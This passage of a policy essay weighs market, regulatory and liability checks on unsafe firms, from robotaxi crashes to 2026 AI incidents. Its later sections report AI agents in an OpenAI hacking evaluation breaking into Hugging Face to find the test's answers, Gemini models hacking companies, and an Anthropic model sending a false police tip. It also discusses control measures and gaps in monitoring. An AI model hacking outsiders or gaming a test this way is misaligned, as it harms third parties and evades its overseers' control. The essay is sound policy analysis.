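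Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars in May 2025 after a series of collisions with gates and chains, and more than 3,000 that December after its cars drove past stopped school buses. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said it contacted NHTSA that day, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The company kept growing, and added roughly 50 million miles to its record between March and June 2026. The contrast with Cruise fits the view that regulators punish concealment more than error, but the child's injuries were also far less serious than those in the Cruise crash.

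### Tesla

Narayanan and Kapoor left Tesla's case open in April 2025 because the company was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Most of Tesla's safety record comes from Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, driver-assistance systems that require the driver to supervise. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another investigation, into traffic violations, covering nearly 2.9 million cars.

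The largest penalty came from a federal jury in Miami in August 2025, over a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car, and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The jury put the harm at $129 million and held Tesla responsible for a third of it and the driver for the rest. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. If the award survives every appeal, Tesla will pay nearly twice the harm done in that crash, more than enough to cover the full cost of one accident. But the verdict came six years after the crash, and most crashes never reach a jury.

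The sum is also small for Tesla. The company was worth about $1.3 trillion in December 2024, according to Mathews, and $243 million is about 0.02% of that. Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, when Texas did not require the kind of state permit that Cruise had lost in California. Each car had an employee in it at first, and Tesla began offering some rides without one in January 2026.

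Tesla is a partial counterexample. It has sold driver assistance for about a decade, through repeated investigations and fatal crashes, without any commercial punishment comparable to Cruise's. The counterexample is weaker because investors don't value Tesla mainly for these systems, but also for its car sales and its plans for robots. Its robotaxi business is too new to be evidence either way. A larger penalty may still come, but one that is always a few years off does little to deter managers making decisions now.

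### What four companies can prove

Narayanan and Kapoor chose their four companies after they knew how most of them had fared. Tesla's outcome is undecided, which leaves three companies, one of which survived. Even if safety had nothing to do with success, the safest of the three would be the survivor one time in three. The safety ratings also depend partly on the outcomes, because investigators and journalists look hardest at a company's safety culture after something has gone wrong.

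Funding is a rival explanation for which companies survived. Alphabet backs Waymo, which raised $16 billion in a single round in February 2026, and Amazon owns Zoox, another robotaxi company still operating. GM, Ford and Volkswagen had car businesses to protect and gave up, and Uber was losing money when it sold its self-driving unit. Funding cannot be the full explanation, since GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, but a patient owner can afford a slower and more careful launch than a company short of cash.

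Technical skill could also explain why safety and commercial success go together. Better software causes fewer crashes and needs less human help, which makes the service cheaper to run. The most skilled company would then be both the safest and the most successful, even if nobody punished unsafe companies. This matters for the wider argument because a less skilled company could not catch up simply by taking more precautions. Cruise's suspension is good evidence that safety failures can cause commercial failure, but the comparison of four companies adds little to that evidence.

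### Harm to customers and harm to bystanders

Studies of share prices cover many more companies. Economists measure how far a company's shares move after bad news, adjusting for the movement of the whole market. If the company loses more market value than the expected fines, damages and other direct costs, economists attribute the difference to lost reputation, meaning customers, suppliers or lenders will be less willing to deal with the company.

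*Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), by Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney, found that airlines lost significant market value after crashes that were their own fault, but not after other crashes. Higher insurance premiums explained only part of the loss. Investors evidently expected passengers to distinguish careless airlines from unlucky ones, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires.

The result was different for pollution. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly examined 478 environmental violations by listed companies between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell by about as much as the legal penalties alone would explain, so customers apparently did not punish the companies as well.

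In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo compared the two kinds of victim by studying penalties that British financial regulators had imposed on companies. When the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, the loss of reputation was nearly nine times the fine. They found no such loss when it had hurt third parties, probably because third parties, unlike customers, have no business to take elsewhere.

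The victims in the San Francisco, Tempe and Miami cases were all bystanders, although other Autopilot crashes have killed Tesla drivers. Passengers might still avoid a robotaxi that hits pedestrians, because they could take it as a sign that the car drives badly. But the defect that caused a Cruise car to drag a woman along a San Francisco street posed little danger to anyone inside the car. The share-price studies give little reason to expect customers to punish a company for that kind of harm, and the serious penalty for Cruise came from the DMV.

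## The AI company incidents of 2026 and the authors' revised view

The California DMV could take Cruise's cars off the road because Cruise needed the agency's permit to run them. No comparable regulator licenses the tests that AI companies run on their own models. In July 2026, it emerged that one of those tests had done damage outside the company that ran it.

While OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit security flaws, hundreds of them reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Nobody at OpenAI had authorised this, which makes it a loss-of-control incident. The break-in lasted four and a half days, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) cites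 a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise its agents were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

The agents took little of value and were not working for a customer. OpenAI's customers therefore had no direct reason to leave, and the share-price studies of pollution and financial misconduct suggest that few would leave because someone else was harmed.

The harm was also harder to trace than a car crash. IST points out that Hugging Face may have detected the intrusion more easily because it is an AI company that uses AI in its own defence. A small business might have noticed nothing. Anthropic found three incidents of its own by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, and the earliest dated from April. According to *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026), Google disclosed in September that its Gemini models had hacked three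 companies in May. Outsiders depend heavily on the companies in such cases to search their records and report what they find. If a company expects to be punished for what it reports but not for staying silent, it has a reason not to search.

### What Kapoor and Narayanan now concede

On 14 September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan published an essay on these incidents. Security practitioners had mostly blamed OpenAI for skipping basic precautions, while AI safety researchers had mostly seen a failure of alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan largely agree with the security practitioners. Known methods of control, which limit what an agent can do whether or not it is aligned, would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But they no longer think existing methods will be enough as agents improve. In 2025 they wrote that keeping control of AI required neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.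 They now call control an unsolved problem that needs research, usable tools and changes inside companies, though they remain cautiously optimistic.

They also write that they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They say they underestimated how unevenly AI improves, so they were surprised by how quickly it got better at hacking.

In 2025, "AI as Normal Technology" relied on buyers and regulators to reject dangerous products. The authors' concession about risks during development and evaluation removes a step from that argument, since OpenAI's test involved no buyers. The paper had assumed that a robot sent to get paperclips would lose its owner's trust as soon as it tried to steal, but OpenAI's agents were stealing for days before OpenAI knew.

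The authors' admission that they were too confident about precautions withdraws a prediction about how companies behave, but it doesn't undermine the economics behind their account of safety races. The break-in harmed Hugging Face, and OpenAI had no real-time monitoring, although the authors had listed it as one of their methods in 2025. The incident therefore fits their explanation of why firms neglect safety and counts against their expectation that market forces would often be enough. OpenAI may also have simply misjudged the danger, in which case a larger penalty might have changed less than the economics suggests.

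Kapoor and Narayanan maintain that the incidents support their continuity hypothesis, under which smaller failures give warning before serious harm. They describe the public reaction as "fierce", credit the AI safety community with keeping up the pressure, and treat whether companies will change as a separate question. This evidence for the hypothesis is real but limited. Many safety researchers expect later agents to learn to reason covertly, so warnings from clumsy agents are weak evidence that skilled ones would give any.

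The authors have changed their proposed remedies more than they say. In 2025 they expected each safety race to need regulation specific to its sector, such as aviation or medicine. They now want policymakers to clarify that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how those companies govern themselves. These standards would apply to a developer before any sector had adopted its product. The authors hope the standards will help "pace the frontier", a phrase they take from Anthropic's chief executive.

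### What the incidents have cost the companies

OpenAI has taken the most visible voluntary steps. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out new rules. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also argue in writing, with evidence, that a model is safe, and the model must undergo a review before it moves from research to internal use and again before release.

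Those pauses probably put OpenAI at a disadvantage, since its competitors could keep working. But OpenAI adopted the measures voluntarily and can drop them. Keeping hacking agents off the open internet is also close to the basic precautions that Kapoor and Narayanan had assumed companies would take without a scandal. Outside scrutiny has also been narrow. OpenAI asked two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behaviour, but IST notes that METR agreed to answer a specific set of questions and not to look for the root cause.

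Legal action has moved more slowly. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the break-in, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), and a House subcommittee requested a briefing. In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force then warned AI companies that it would not tolerate late reporting or failure to repair harm.

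The European Commission could go further. Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Under the AI Act, it can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the law has the same gap that Kapoor and Narayanan found in their own essay. The Commission was also slower to act than the California DMV, which suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the San Francisco crash. More than four months after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, the Commission was reportedly still preparing to open a case.

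Private lawsuits have mostly concerned products already on sale. In August, Axios counted a dozen suits against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and a public nuisance. Like crash victims, they can point to a product and an injury.

The clearest market event was Anthropic's flotation on 19 November, less than six weeks after it disclosed the false police tip. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest flotation on record and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion in the first day's trading, according to the Associated Press. *Fortune* reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by 4 December.

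The flotation is weak evidence of whether the incidents concerned investors. Anthropic had no public share price when it made its disclosures, so nobody could see whether the news moved it. Investors knew about the incidents when they bought, so the offer price may already have included a discount that nobody can observe. An expected penalty of $10 billion would take about 0.6% off a company worth $1.75 trillion, far less than the 17% the shares rose on their first day. Even a complete lack of concern would not show that the harm was minor, because investors may have expected other people to bear it.

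### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes a law for the leading AI companies. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. It would also make the companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

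Anthropic could slow down without a law, so Amodei's request for one implies that a company that slowed alone would lose ground to its rivals. This is how Narayanan and Kapoor describe a safety race. The request is good evidence that the pressure exists because Amodei heads a leading developer, though a company that wants the government to restrain its competitors has an obvious reason to describe things this way.

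David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than small ones, and a compulsory wait could make it harder for trailing companies to catch up. Senator Josh Hawley had complained in September that AI executives wanted an exemption from competition law as a reward for their warnings. But Amodei's plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training, and a rule that suits the company proposing it can still stop rivals from cutting precautions. Sacks's charge is a good reason to have someone else write the thresholds, but it does not address Amodei's point about competition.

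### Making the developer pay

Sacks and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, argue that existing liability law would do more than new rules to keep AI companies careful. Lawyers doubt that existing law is broad enough. According to Stanciuc, the main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. It can also be unclear whether the developer or the business using its model is to blame. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds the gaps especially serious for developers.

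Victims can still sue for negligence, but they must prove that a company failed to take reasonable care. That might work well for Hugging Face, since OpenAI was both developer and user. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that cybersecurity standards from several years ago would have prevented the recent testing failures, and suggests that Congress could require companies to report such incidents. A reporting duty would address the problem of tracing harm, because companies would no longer be free to stay silent.

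Negligence liability is a weaker check when a careful company causes harm anyway. Porcaro proposes treating advanced AI like dynamite blasting or nuclear waste, which US law calls "ultrahazardous" because serious risk remains even with every precaution. Anyone who carries on such an activity is strictly liable, meaning they pay for the harm however careful they were. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, makes much the same comparison.

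Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove fault, and judges would not have to work out what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months. Strict liability would also affect how many risky tests a company runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a carefully run test is worth $600,000 to a company and exposes outsiders to $1 million of expected harm. Under negligence, the company owes nothing for harm that reasonable care could not prevent, so it runs the test. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $400,000, so it does not run the test. Similarly, the entrepreneur Mathias Biilmann argues in *Natural pacing through human accountability* (2026) that holding companies responsible for their systems would slow development to a natural pace.

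Porcaro admits that the case is no "slam-dunk", because courts have traditionally reserved the ultrahazardous category for physical harm, not stolen data. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they consider AI socially useful. Congress could impose it instead. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care, while a bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make them liable only for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

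None of this helps when the harm is greater than the company's worth, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, wants the law to hold companies liable for catastrophic risks as well as for the conduct of their agents. In an earlier commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages after a small accident that could easily have become a catastrophe, while the company could still pay. Suppose an accident does $10 million of damage, and one in a hundred such accidents would instead cost $1 trillion. A court that added the expected cost of the catastrophe would charge about $10 billion more, so the company would have to pay for the larger risk before a catastrophe happened.

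The difficulty with Weil's proposal is that no court could measure the figure of one in a hundred. The award would also be a thousand times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensatory damages are constitutional. Even so, the proposal is the most direct reply to the claim that punishment must always come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

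Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, argue that courts are slow and that lawyers settle most cases, so nobody investigates what went wrong. They want the leading AI companies to form a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, that would enforce safety standards, review members' accidents and fund shared safety research. Unlike an ordinary lawsuit, this would give each member a financial reason to care about the others' precautions. If three members split a $9 billion claim equally, each pays $3 billion, including the two that did nothing wrong. But the careless member pays $3 billion instead of $9 billion, so the scheme would weaken deterrence unless the insurer charged risky members much more. The members might also agree to be lenient with one another.

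Insurance and lawsuits both require somebody to collect from. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Eric Alston proposes automated penalties backed by bonds for cases where an agent's owner is anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, or where harm arises from many agents interacting. Money set aside beforehand would remain available even if the owner vanished, so this proposal is the closest match for the case that worried Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025, an agent that escapes from an obscure company. It would still require a way to stop agents without a bond from operating.

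Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, supports liability but objects to using it as a reason not to regulate. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) replies to Sacks and the investor Joe Lonsdale that aviation has and needs both liability and regulation. At a 2023 Senate hearing, Hawley asked Marcus why Congress should not simply let people sue, arguing that the companies an agency is supposed to watch usually end up controlling it. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley now supports both liability and regulation, as do Kapoor and Narayanan.

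Regulation would remove the delay. An inspector who visited OpenAI in the spring of 2026 could have seen that nobody was monitoring the agents in real time and stopped the test before Hugging Face had grounds to sue.
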